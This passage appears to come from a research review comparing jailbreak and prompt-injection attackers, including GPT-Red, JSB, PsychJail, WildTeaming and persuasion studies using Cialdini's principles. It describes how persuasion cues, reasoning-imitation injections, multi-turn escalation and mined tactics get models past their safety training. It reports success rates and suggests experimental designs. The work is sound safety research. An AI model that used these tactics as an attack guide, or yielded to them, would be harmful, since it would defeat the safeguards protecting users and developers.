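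Both versions used the same attacking model and budget, and neither worked through a list of tactics, so feedback probably explains the difference. The task was to make a model break its developer's instructions, for example by revealing a PIN, which differs slightly from getting harmful information. The result is good evidence that feedback helps, but it can't show whether feedback helps more than a list does.

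### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when its final attack succeeds and obeys the rules of the scenario, such as changing only one web page. A defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could win by refusing to do anything.

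Most of the training was on prompt injection, with a smaller part on jailbreaks. In the jailbreak tasks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score and the defender is trained to lower it. For instance, GPT-Red gets no reward for a request that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, the model from which they trained GPT-Red, roughly matched the human rate when it had to write a single attack without seeing the target respond. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

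These steps fit the third view, but access to the target gives an attacker extra tries as well as feedback. Another experiment provides more evidence about training. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same tools for ten data theft tasks. GPT-5.5 kept pace on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to make progress.

The 13% success rate for people seems low beside the 100% in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. The targets and scenarios were different, and success was probably counted differently too. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average success rate. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. A contest with fixed scenarios does little to measure that ability.

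GPT-Red may also have gone beyond existing lists. Early in training it wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it began to plant text that imitates the target's reasoning, which the target may treat as its own conclusion. According to OpenAI, such attacks reached success rates of 95% or more on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say the tactic was new when GPT-Red found it, and that another team independently discovered it at about the same time. This is better evidence of a new tactic than anything from the attackers that write their own strategy libraries. However, the tactic is for prompt injection, and training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the main reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent models.

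### Whether a learning target keeps attacks varied

An attacker that adapts to one target may learn only that target's weaknesses. In preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues say that adding many defenders with different strengths prevented this, because no single attack worked on all of them. They also trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models, and the attacks it found for one model often failed on the others. They give no measure of how narrow the single-defender attacks became.

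Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote harmful and harmless requests, and won if the defender gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request. The defender won if it avoided both. The attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

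The difference in tactics was larger. The researchers had GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each attacker to a published list of 35 tactics, choosing the dominant one each time. They then calculated the effective number of tactics, 2^H, where

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is the share of attacks that use each tactic. If the attacks were spread evenly over four tactics, the effective number would be four. The attacker with a fixed target used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed context, for 86.3% of its attacks, and its effective number was 1.9. With self-play the number was 4.6, and no tactic exceeded 30%.

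This is an improvement, but five tactics still account for 99% of the self-play attacks. An attacker told to work through the same list would have tried the other thirty as well. Adapting to a changing target seems to reduce repetition but falls far short of full coverage.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also describe some of the attacks as novel. Their classification can't support this, because GPT-4o had to choose from the 35 known tactics. Their other evidence is that the trained attacker's prompts were much less predictable to the original model than that model's own prompts, but unusual wording would have the same effect.

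It is also unclear whether a learning target is enough to keep attacks varied. In Tava's experiments it only delayed the loss of variety, and GPT-Red's attacks became less varied against a single defender even though that defender was also learning. Liu, Jiang and colleagues got a better result, but the attackers, rewards and length of training all differed, and any of these might explain it.

### Six listed strategies and a more informative judge

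If feedback is the main limit, an attacker with a short fixed list should do well once it gets better feedback. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attacker, the Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB). Its list has four strategies for getting past a refusal (role play, obfuscation, claims of authority and splitting up the request) and two for making an answer more specific or more complete.

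The judge, a model called Jev, estimates the probability that the target engaged with the request and rates how specific the answer is. JSB multiplies the two:

score = P(engaged) × specificity.

An answer that almost certainly engages (0.9) but is vague (0.2) scores 0.18. With a specificity of 0.8, it would score 0.72, just above the threshold at which the search stops. Jev also rates relevance and completeness.

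JSB runs six lines of attack in parallel. If a line's score improves and the target is engaging, JSB works on specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise it switches to a strategy it hasn't yet tried in that line. When a line has tried all six strategies and is still stuck, it restarts from the best conversation found in any line.

With ten queries per request, JSB succeeded on 84.4% of 100 AdvBench requests, averaged across five small open models. TAP, which extends PAIR by branching into several prompts and dropping the weak ones, reached 72.6%. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 59.6% and PAIR 58.8%. The ten-query limit hurt AutoDAN-Turbo's results, since in its designers' own tests it had outperformed PAIR only after many more attempts.

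Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent small model from Anthropic, was much harder to break. With ten queries, JSB succeeded on 19% of requests and TAP on 15%, a difference of four requests. With forty, JSB reached 31% and TAP 25%. Extra queries helped JSB more here than on the open models, where going from ten to forty raised its average by only 2.4 points.

Tan and colleagues credit the richer feedback for JSB's success, but part of the early lead may come from the list. With only five queries, JSB was 12 to 14 points ahead of the next best method on three of the open models. If JSB cycles through its six lines, the first five queries are all opening attempts, written before any feedback and spread over four strategies. The judge could still have helped by picking the best of the five answers, but that wouldn't help the attacker adapt.

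Replacing the attacking model also gave an ambiguous result. When Tan and colleagues swapped Mixtral for the older Vicuna 13B, success on one target fell from 76% to 32% for TAP but only from 86% to 78% for JSB. The judge's detailed ratings may have made up for the weaker attacker, or the attacker may have benefited from being told which strategy to use. The main experiments don't include JSB's list with an ordinary judge, or its judge without the list, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

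Tan and colleagues concede that the predefined strategies may limit JSB's ability to discover new ones. They also tested only lightweight commercial models.

### Stronger attackers with the same methods

The third view also predicts that a stronger model will use the same tactics more effectively. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* on over 600 pairings of attacker and target. They used four existing methods: PAIR, TAP, a version of PAP, and Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns. They first removed the safety training of 22 open models so that none would refuse to act as the attacker.

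An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. For each target, the researchers also related the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), to the gap in capability between attacker and target. This gives an S-shaped curve, in which success is high while the attacker is more capable and drops steeply once the target is. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training.

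Since the methods stayed the same, a longer list of tactics can't explain why some attackers did better. Panfilov and colleagues also found that when the attacker had many tries, which judge guided the attack made no difference to success. Together with the results for JSB, this suggests that a better judge mainly reduces the number of queries an attack needs.

However, Panfilov and colleagues point out that automated attacks don't naturally produce some tactics that people have found, such as putting a request in the past tense. Once found, these tactics work on many models. A stronger attacker might use such a tactic better when given it, but might never come up with it alone.

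### Separating the list from everything else

Most of these comparisons change several things at once.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: search or fixed template | Tactics, feedback and number of tries | Targets and tasks |
| Wallace and colleagues: tries with or without feedback | Feedback | Attacking model, number of queries, no list |
| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-Red or people | The attacker and its training, feedback and probably the number of tries | Target and scenarios |
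| Liu, Jiang and colleagues: learning or fixed target | Whether the target learns | Starting model, no list |
| Tan and colleagues: JSB or TAP | List, judge and search procedure | Attacking model and number of queries |
| Panfilov and colleagues: weaker or stronger attackers | Attacking model | Attack methods and number of tries |

The two comparisons that come closest to isolating feedback and attacker strength show that both matter. But neither varies the list, so they can't show that the list matters less. A direct test would use four versions of one attacker, with and without a list and with and without feedback, all with the same number of queries. If the third view is right, removing feedback should reduce the attacker's success much more than removing the list, and the list should help a stronger attacker even less.

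Until someone runs that test, the AutoDAN-Turbo experiments offer a rough comparison. A stronger attacking model raised success far more than the seven human strategies did, so on typical targets the attacker's skill probably matters more than a few extra tactics.

The view is weaker for well-protected targets. AutoRISE had feedback, a capable attacking model and many tries, but nearly all its successes on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini came from two techniques that weren't on its starting list.

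## Does persuasion itself make models comply?

Zeng and colleagues took their list of persuasion techniques from social science because they expected models to respond to persuasion much as people do. But a persuasive rewrite also adds context, softens the wording and makes the purpose of a request harder to see, and any of these could be why the model complies.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) gives the example of a request to build a tool for getting round government censorship. The rewritten request appeals to unity by calling on the model to stand together with the user, but it also mentions online freedom and privacy, which are good reasons to help. If a model complies with the rewritten request, the appeal to unity may have worked, or the request may just have looked less harmful.

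A persuasion technique causes compliance if adding it, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, makes the model more likely to answer. It is only a label if the prompts it describes would have worked just as well without it. If the techniques are only labels, a list of them could still help an attacker write forty different kinds of prompt. But there would be no special reason to take the list from social science, and a list of forty writing styles might work as well. Research on what persuades people would also be a poor guide to what works on models.

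Zeng and colleagues compared persuasive prompts with plain requests, so their results fit either explanation.

### Seven rewrites against one request

Much of the later work uses a shorter list, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. People defer to experts (authority), stay consistent with what they have agreed to (commitment), help those they like (liking), return favours (reciprocity), want what is running out (scarcity), copy others (social proof) and favour their own group (unity).

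Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam had a model without safety training rewrite each of the 520 AdvBench requests seven times, once for each principle. They sent the results to six open models and counted a request as successful if any of its seven versions worked. For comparison, they sent each original request once.

Comparing seven tries with one is unfair, so the last column of the table shows how often at least one of seven independent tries would succeed if each had the plain request's success rate. Actual repeats of the plain request would succeed somewhat less often, because some requests are harder than others.

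| Target | Plain request, one try | Any of seven persuasive versions | Seven tries at the plain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 28% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 30% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 29% | 5% |

For Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, the extra tries could explain the whole gain. For the other three models, rewriting the request clearly helped. But the study didn't test plain paraphrases, so it can't show whether the persuasion mattered or whether any fluent rewrite would have worked as well.

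The study also ranks the principles for each model by how informative the harmful answers were. Scarcity came first on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority on Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity came last on every model except Llama 3, where authority came last. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam call these rankings persuasive fingerprints. The rankings are fairer than the comparison with plain requests because every principle had the same rewriter and the same number of tries. However, the rewriter may have added more context for some principles than for others, and reciprocity relies on a favour, which is hard to do in a single message.

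They also tested logical appeal, the strongest technique on Zeng and colleagues' list. On four of the six models, it alone succeeded on more requests than all seven of Cialdini's principles combined. A logical appeal consists mostly of reasons for the request, so it is one of the hardest techniques to separate from added context.

### Matched controls

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro, Cialdini and colleagues addressed the problem with matched controls. For each of the seven principles, they wrote one prompt that used it and another of similar length, tone and context that left it out or neutralised it. In one authority prompt, the user says a world-famous AI developer has promised that the model will help. In the other, the promise comes from someone who knows nothing about AI.

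The experiment asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated local anaesthetic. Each combination of request, principle and version was tested in 1,000 conversations, for a total of 28,000. Compliance averaged 33% with the control prompts and 72% with the persuasive ones.

The table shows compliance first without and then with each principle. The last column comes from a 2026 follow-up by the same team on newer models.

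| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six other substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

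The authority result is strong evidence that a persuasive cue can cause compliance. The two prompts differ only in who made the promise, and compliance with the lidocaine request rose from 5% to 95%.

However, incidental wording in the control prompts changed compliance about as much as the strongest principle did. Across the seven controls, none of which was meant to contain the principle under test, compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The bare request had the lowest rate, and the control for liking, which praised humanity instead of the model before asking for a favour, had the highest.

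The control prompt for social proof stated that only 8% of other models had agreed to insult the user, which should lower compliance if social proof works. Yet GPT-4o mini complied 90% of the time, compared with 19% for the bare request. The prompt also mentioned a study and stated that the user was fine with being insulted, which probably explains the high compliance.

Commitment had the largest effect, but its control was the worst matched. In the persuasive version, the model first answers a milder request of the same kind, while the control has no earlier exchange. The experiment can't show whether the model is staying consistent with its first answer, as a person might, or continuing a pattern in which requests like this get answers.

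The effect also shrank in further tests. With three other insults and two other drugs, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points, and only commitment kept its rank. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, the team tested 49 combinations of principle and request. They excluded 12 where the control already had 100% compliance and 10 where neither prompt ever produced compliance. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If the 22 excluded combinations count as no effect, the average gain across all 49 is under six percentage points.

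### Closer pairs on newer models

The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, counting partial answers as compliance. Every persuasion principle raised compliance in all three models, and the increase was statistically significant for 19 of the 21 combinations of model and principle.

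Several of the new pairs differ by only a few words. In the unity pair, the person asking is either a stranger or the listener's sister. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that this change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid from 6% to 66%.

But even a few words can change what a request implies. A sister's question may seem more innocent than a stranger's. In the authority pair, Marie Curie asks the question instead of a stranger, and a famous chemist has an obvious reason to ask about chemistry. A model that considers a request's likely purpose could treat the two versions differently without being susceptible to social pressure.

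This explanation works less well for reciprocity. In both versions of that pair, the user gives the model notes on a related substance. The user photographed the notes in one version and copied them out by hand in the other. The extra effort gives the model almost no information about the user's purpose, yet compliance rose from 24% to 31%. This small effect is probably better evidence of persuasion than the much larger effect for unity.

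In an interview for Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that a model was more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured compliance, but that citing a survey of AIs had no effect. This suggests that mentioning a survey is not enough by itself. The interview gives no figures, so the evidence is promising but preliminary.

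The number of conversations makes the averages look more general than they are. Meincke and colleagues wrote one pair of prompts for each principle, then filled in the different substances. With 18,000 conversations per principle, they measured the effect of that pair very precisely but learned little about the effects of other wordings. Given how much the controls varied in 2025, ten pairs with a tenth of the conversations each would have been more informative.

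The researchers also selected their prompts to some extent. Dolan reports that compliance fell sharply when newer models detected a persuasion tactic, so the researchers had to make the cues less obvious. Their results show that subtle persuasion can work, but not whether a typical persuasive prompt would.

### Techniques that backfire

If models had learned to respond to persuasion as people do, a technique should usually push both in the same direction. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested this with door-in-the-face, which is also on Zeng and colleagues' list. The persuader makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment on people, this raised agreement from 17% to 50%.

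Jordan used 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about real institutions. The large request might be to rank every institution of some kind, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The small request was to name just one institution. It was worded identically in every condition, so neither softer phrasing nor a change of topic could explain a difference in compliance.

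Claude Opus 5 complied with the small request 29% of the time when asked directly and 66% of the time after refusing the large one. Compliance also rose on three other Claude models, but it fell from 59% to 43% on GPT-5.6 Sol, from 25% to 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 30% to 14% on Claude Haiku 4.5. It hardly changed on two smaller models.

Jordan also had the models refuse an unrelated large request first. All nine models complied less after this than after refusing a related one, so the step down from a larger request seems to affect compliance. But the technique's overall effect can be positive or negative depending on the model, so a ranking of techniques from research on people, or even from another model, may not carry over.

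The opinion questions were also a favourable case for persuasion. When Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, no model complied significantly more after door-in-the-face, and Opus 5 complied 13 points less. Changing what the request asked for had a far larger effect. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests to explain the same topic, and the models no longer refused 263 of them. A persuasive rewrite that also changes the request in this way could appear very successful even if the persuasion had no effect.

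Claiming authority can also make models refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) asked small models questions about criminal law and found that they refused more often when the user claimed to be asking on behalf of a lawyer or a supreme court. The researchers then paraphrased these claims, keeping length and style the same, and retested them on the category that models refused most. Refusals stayed well above the rate without any claim, but the size of the increase depended on the wording. On one model, Apertus, the paraphrased lawyer claim drew 57 refusals in 200 questions, compared with 34 for the original wording.

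On factual questions, authority has more of the expected effect. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) suggested the same wrong answer to a model each time and varied only how authoritative the source sounded. Models switched to the wrong answer least often when the source was hedged, and more often as its authority increased. But accepting a fact from an expert is different from accepting an expert's permission to do harm, and safety training can make a model less likely to act on such permission.

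### Attackers trained to persuade

*PsychJail* offers a different kind of evidence. Its attacker learns which of Zeng and colleagues' forty techniques to use over a conversation. On each turn, the attacker writes an analysis of the target's last reply, names a technique, and writes a message, which is the only part the target sees.

The attacker first learned this format from 5,686 example conversations, including ones in which the attack had failed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following the format and for early success. The success part of the reward is

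max(sₜ / t),

where sₜ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer on turn t is harmful. An answer scoring 0.9 is worth 0.9 on the first turn but only 0.3 on the third. The attacker gets this reward only if all five of its turns follow the format.

PsychJail had an average success rate of 87.3% across four small open models and three sets of requests. TROJail, which also trains an attacker over whole conversations but has no list of persuasion techniques, reached 86.2%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the 1.1-point gap doesn't measure the value of the list. But such a small gap makes a large benefit from the list unlikely on these models.

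The researchers tested PsychJail with various parts removed, using Qwen2.5 7B as the target, but they didn't train it without the list, which would have been the most useful test. The full system succeeded 93% of the time. Success fell to 67% without the example conversations, mainly because the attacker struggled to produce the required format. It fell to 88% when the attacker could earn the success reward without writing an analysis on every turn. *PsychJail* treats the drop to 88% as evidence for its theory of persuasion, but the reward checked only that an analysis was present, not that it was right. This version still had all forty techniques, yet it did worse than TROJail, which reached 92% on the same target.

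For every target, the median success came on the first turn, and the average came between turns 1.2 and 1.4. An attacker has no reply to adapt to on the first turn, so most successes provide little evidence that PsychJail learned to adapt its persuasion to the target's replies, as it was designed to.

The attacker also ended up with a narrow set of techniques. It never used 13 of the forty, and its successes were about as concentrated as if they had been split evenly among two to three and a half techniques, depending on the target. Storytelling and logical appeal, which add context almost by definition, accounted for the most successes. Techniques based on relationships and commitment, whose success is harder to explain by added context, accounted for 7.8% of successes on Mistral 7B and at most 2.5% on the other targets.

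*PsychJail* shows that the labels are mostly accurate. Two models acting as judges agreed that 86% of the messages used the technique the attacker had named. When 500 messages were given false labels, both judges accepted the label only 1.9% of the time. So a message labelled "storytelling" usually tells a story. These checks don't test whether the story persuades the target or only disguises the request. The false labels were shown only to the judges and weren't used in the attacks.

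Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test in *Before the Script, Set the Stage* by removing parts of a persuasion list. Their attacker, BLUEPRINT, combines 18 factors from social psychology over four turns, while a separate component keeps the invented situation consistent. They tested it on GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, with 80 requests.

| Part removed | Requests broken |
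|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Factors that make the task concrete and doable | 56.2% |
| Promise of a benefit | 57.5% |
| Consistent situation | 68.8% |
| Relationship factors | 71.2% |
| Pressure factors | 71.2% |
| Appeals to legitimacy and norms | 77.5% |

The largest drop in success came from removing the factors that make a task concrete, which is closer to changing the request than to persuasion in the ordinary sense. Removing promises of a benefit, a more familiar kind of persuasion, lowered success almost as much. But on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, conversations that promised a benefit early succeeded less often than those that didn't. The smaller differences amount to two or three requests out of 80 and could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and not causal, and they never removed all 18 factors at once.

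Persuasion seems to cause compliance in some cases, but it is probably not the main reason that attackers with persuasion lists succeed. In the cleanest comparisons, its effects are modest or differ in direction between models, while changing the context or the request itself can affect compliance much more.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary only the persuasion and keep the request, the prompt's length and any disguise the same. Researchers could start with requests that the target normally refuses and write a fixed background for each one, saying who is asking and why. They would then compare two prompts that share this background and end with the same request, word for word. One would add a persuasion technique, and the other would add neutral text of the same length. Testing the request alone would also show how much the background contributes.

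The researchers could test whether the persuasion techniques matter by telling the rewriting model to apply a technique that doesn't exist, or by giving it a real technique's name with the definition of something unrelated to persuasion. If these prompts worked as well as the genuine ones, the benefit would come from rewriting the request in many ways rather than from the techniques themselves. The researchers could also retrain PsychJail with forty arbitrary writing styles in place of the forty techniques.

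Each technique would need many wordings, since a single pair of prompts can give a misleading answer even when the test is repeated many times. Human readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment should check that the technique is present and that both versions seem equally harmful. For conversations, *PsychJail* suggests pausing at the same point in the dialogue, assigning the next technique at random, and having a strong outside model write the message. This would prevent the attacker from using certain techniques mainly on easier requests.

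The design would work well for flattery, favours or scarcity, which researchers can add without changing the reason for a request. It would work much less well for logical appeal and storytelling, the techniques that PsychJail relied on most. A logical appeal consists of the reasons it gives, so there may be no way to remove the persuasion while holding the context fixed.

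## Do human attackers use tactics that the lists leave out?

A list of tactics limits an attacker only if tactics outside the list work. People who jailbreak models don't have to follow a list, so their attacks are a good place to look for missing tactics. If those attacks often succeed with tactics that Zeng and colleagues or Samvelyan and colleagues didn't list, the lists limit attackers who rely on them. Otherwise, any limit must have another cause.

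Human attackers clearly use many tactics that these two short lists leave out. The broadest taxonomies seem to cover almost all the tactics people use, but researchers built those taxonomies partly from the same kinds of attacks.

### Mining tactics from chat logs

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) takes its tactics from chat users who had not been asked to test a model. The researchers searched two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the message or the answer. They then sent these messages to Tulu 2 7B, an open model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew an answer Llama Guard classified as harmful.

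Next, the researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics they found. For each prompt, GPT-4 then extracted the plain request and listed the tactics around it, using the 35 where they applied and naming and defining new ones where they didn't. It also had to quote the passage that used each tactic. This produced 105,438 labels, or about six per prompt.

Many of the labels were different names for the same thing, so the researchers grouped definitions with similar meanings into 5,688 clusters.

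The 35 tactics found by hand are enough to show gaps in the short lists. They include dictating the format of the answer, adding irrelevant instructions, hiding the request inside another task, and presenting it as a play script or a data table. Only a handful, such as asking politely or giving the request a noble purpose, resemble the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues. Rainbow Teaming's ten styles include role play, but not dictated formats or irrelevant instructions. All the prompts had worked on Tulu 2, although some might have worked just as well without the tactic.

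The mining probably misses some tactics too. A moderation filter is likely to detect plainly worded requests more easily than encoded ones, so the first step may have missed some ciphers. The mining also left out tactics that need several turns. Many of the example prompts ask for sexual stories or role play, so the tactics partly reflect what these users wanted.

### How many clusters are distinct tactics

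The researchers ran the same extraction on other collections of jailbreaks. The shared templates in the table are prompts that people wrote and passed around online.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Clusters of tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Shared templates | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.7 |
| Persuasive prompts (PAP) | 398 | 118 | 3.9 |

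*WILDTEAMING at Scale* presents the first row as evidence that ordinary users use a much richer set of tactics than known attacks do. But the chat logs supplied about 40 times as many prompts as each automated attacker, and a larger sample tends to contain more clusters. A fairer test would have drawn 400 prompts from the logs. The closest available comparison uses the shared templates, which contain about three times as many clusters as PAIR's prompts, from fewer than twice as many prompts. Human-written jailbreaks therefore do seem more varied.

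The row for persuasive prompts suggests that the clusters greatly overstate the number of distinct tactics. Zeng and colleagues' method applies one of forty techniques to each prompt, yet GPT-4 found almost four tactics per prompt and 118 clusters overall. GPT-4 probably split single techniques into several. The prompts may also contain some other tactics, but Zeng and colleagues found little such overlap in their own prompts.

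If the count from the chat logs were also inflated threefold, about 1,900 distinct tactics would remain. The true number is probably much lower, because each additional prompt may describe an old tactic in new words. Some of the tactics the researchers call novel also closely resemble ones listed elsewhere. One of their examples is disguising harm as humour, and Giarrusso and colleagues cite a classification from the same year that already includes "joking pretext".

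### Random and learned combinations

To attack a model, WildTeaming picks several mined tactics at random and has Mixtral use them to rewrite a harmful request. Separate filters discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or become too mild. In the main tests, every attack also used one fixed tactic, a closing sentence that leads into the answer, because it also appears in PAIR's instructions.

On 159 requests from *HarmBench*, WildTeaming found at least one successful attack about as often as PAIR did. The success rates were 80% for WildTeaming and 79% for PAIR on GPT-4, and 93% and 94% on Vicuna 7B.

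WildTeaming did much better at finding several different attacks on the same request. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five different attacks within thirty tries, then averaged the five rates. A method that always found one attack but never a second would score 20%. On Vicuna, PAIR scored 60% and WildTeaming 88%, while AutoDAN, which predates AutoDAN-Turbo and evolves prompts written by people, scored 19%. On GPT-4, PAIR scored 45% and WildTeaming 60%.

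Two attacks counted as different if their meanings were far enough apart, even if they used the same tactics. The researchers also counted clusters of tactics in the successful attacks. On Vicuna, they found 55 for WildTeaming and 27 for PAIR, and on GPT-4 they found 39 and 29. WildTeaming had more on both models, but its counts are small for an attacker that draws at random from thousands of clusters. Mixtral may not have used some of the tactics it was given, or many of the clusters may describe the same tactic in different words.

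The comparison with PAIR also doesn't show that tactics from real users are better than other tactics, because giving the attacker a different random set of instructions each time would produce variety with almost any list of tactics. A version of WildTeaming that drew on the forty persuasion techniques would have been a useful control.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept the mined tactics but used a program that learns what to choose instead of choosing at random. The program draws on about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics from WildTeaming's data, which give over 8 trillion combinations when each request is paired with two tactics.

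Before each attack, the program draws 500 candidate combinations at random. A small neural network estimates how well each will do, and then draws a score for candidate *k* from a normal distribution,

r̂ₖ ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²),

where μₖ is the network's estimate and σₖ measures its uncertainty. The candidate with the highest score goes to the attacking model. Suppose one candidate has an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.3. The second would get the higher score about a quarter of the time, so the program keeps trying unfamiliar combinations. After the attack, the judge's verdict updates the network. A combination that succeeded can't be used again, which forces the network to learn what successful combinations have in common.

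Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attacks on each target with random choice and with two versions of the network, one of which explored more.

| Target | Random choice | Learned choice, more exploration | Learned choice, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

All three columns use the same tactics, attacking model and judge. Better choices raised success fivefold on Llama 3 70B, which supports the view that adapting to the target matters more than the list of tactics. However, the network also chose the harmful requests, so it could have raised its success rate by learning which ones the target answers readily, as Rainbow Teaming can within a risk category. Zymet and colleagues also report beating several recent adaptive attackers on *HarmBench*, where the requests are fixed, so easy requests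 probably don't explain the whole increase.

The learned version can't add tactics to its store, so it can't use any that were absent from the chat logs. But it is also far from exhausting the list it has, since a run covers at most 5 million candidates, less than one in a million of the combinations with two tactics.

### People and programs against the same defences

Chat logs show what ordinary users do. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested experienced red-teamers against four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 *HarmBench* requests, with a limit of 30 minutes per person. Other reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

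The researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. Human attackers still succeeded on more requests against all three, by 20 to 65 percentage points. Against the fourth defence, Cygnet, they succeeded 70% of the time. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but in a different setup.

These figures are from 2024 and provide little evidence about lists. None of the six automated attacks worked through a broad list of tactics. All six were single-turn, whereas 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. People had several advantages at once, as they did in the later contest run by Nasr and colleagues. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates.

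The tactics were mostly familiar. For each jailbreak, the red-teamer chose one main tactic from seven that the company had developed over dozens of commercial projects. Three of the seven worked against all four defences: obfuscation, leading the model towards the harmful request over several turns, and asking directly. The red-teamers seem to have succeeded largely through persistence and conversation, without exotic tactics. But a red-teamer who invented a new tactic would still have had to classify it as one of the seven.

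Another of their tests suggests that knowledge of the subject can matter as much as tactics. The red-teamers tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. They again beat the automated attacks, by 26 points. But even without a time limit, they did worse than on any of the *HarmBench* defences, possibly because none of them had technical training in biosecurity.

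### The challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*

Giarrusso and colleagues classified human attacks in more detail. Their students attacked a small model, Minerva 7B, on nine tasks. Each task was to make the model produce biased or harmful content, give false information, break an arbitrary rule, or reveal a hidden word. The students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations, or 14%.

The taxonomy has three levels, with seven families at the top. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand and could give each one several labels. The last two rows of the table are separate from the families. "Ready-made triggers" are strings of text that programs found in earlier studies and students were allowed to copy.

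| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Planting false premises, bad examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| Claiming special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Ready-made triggers | 51 | 23.5% |
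| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

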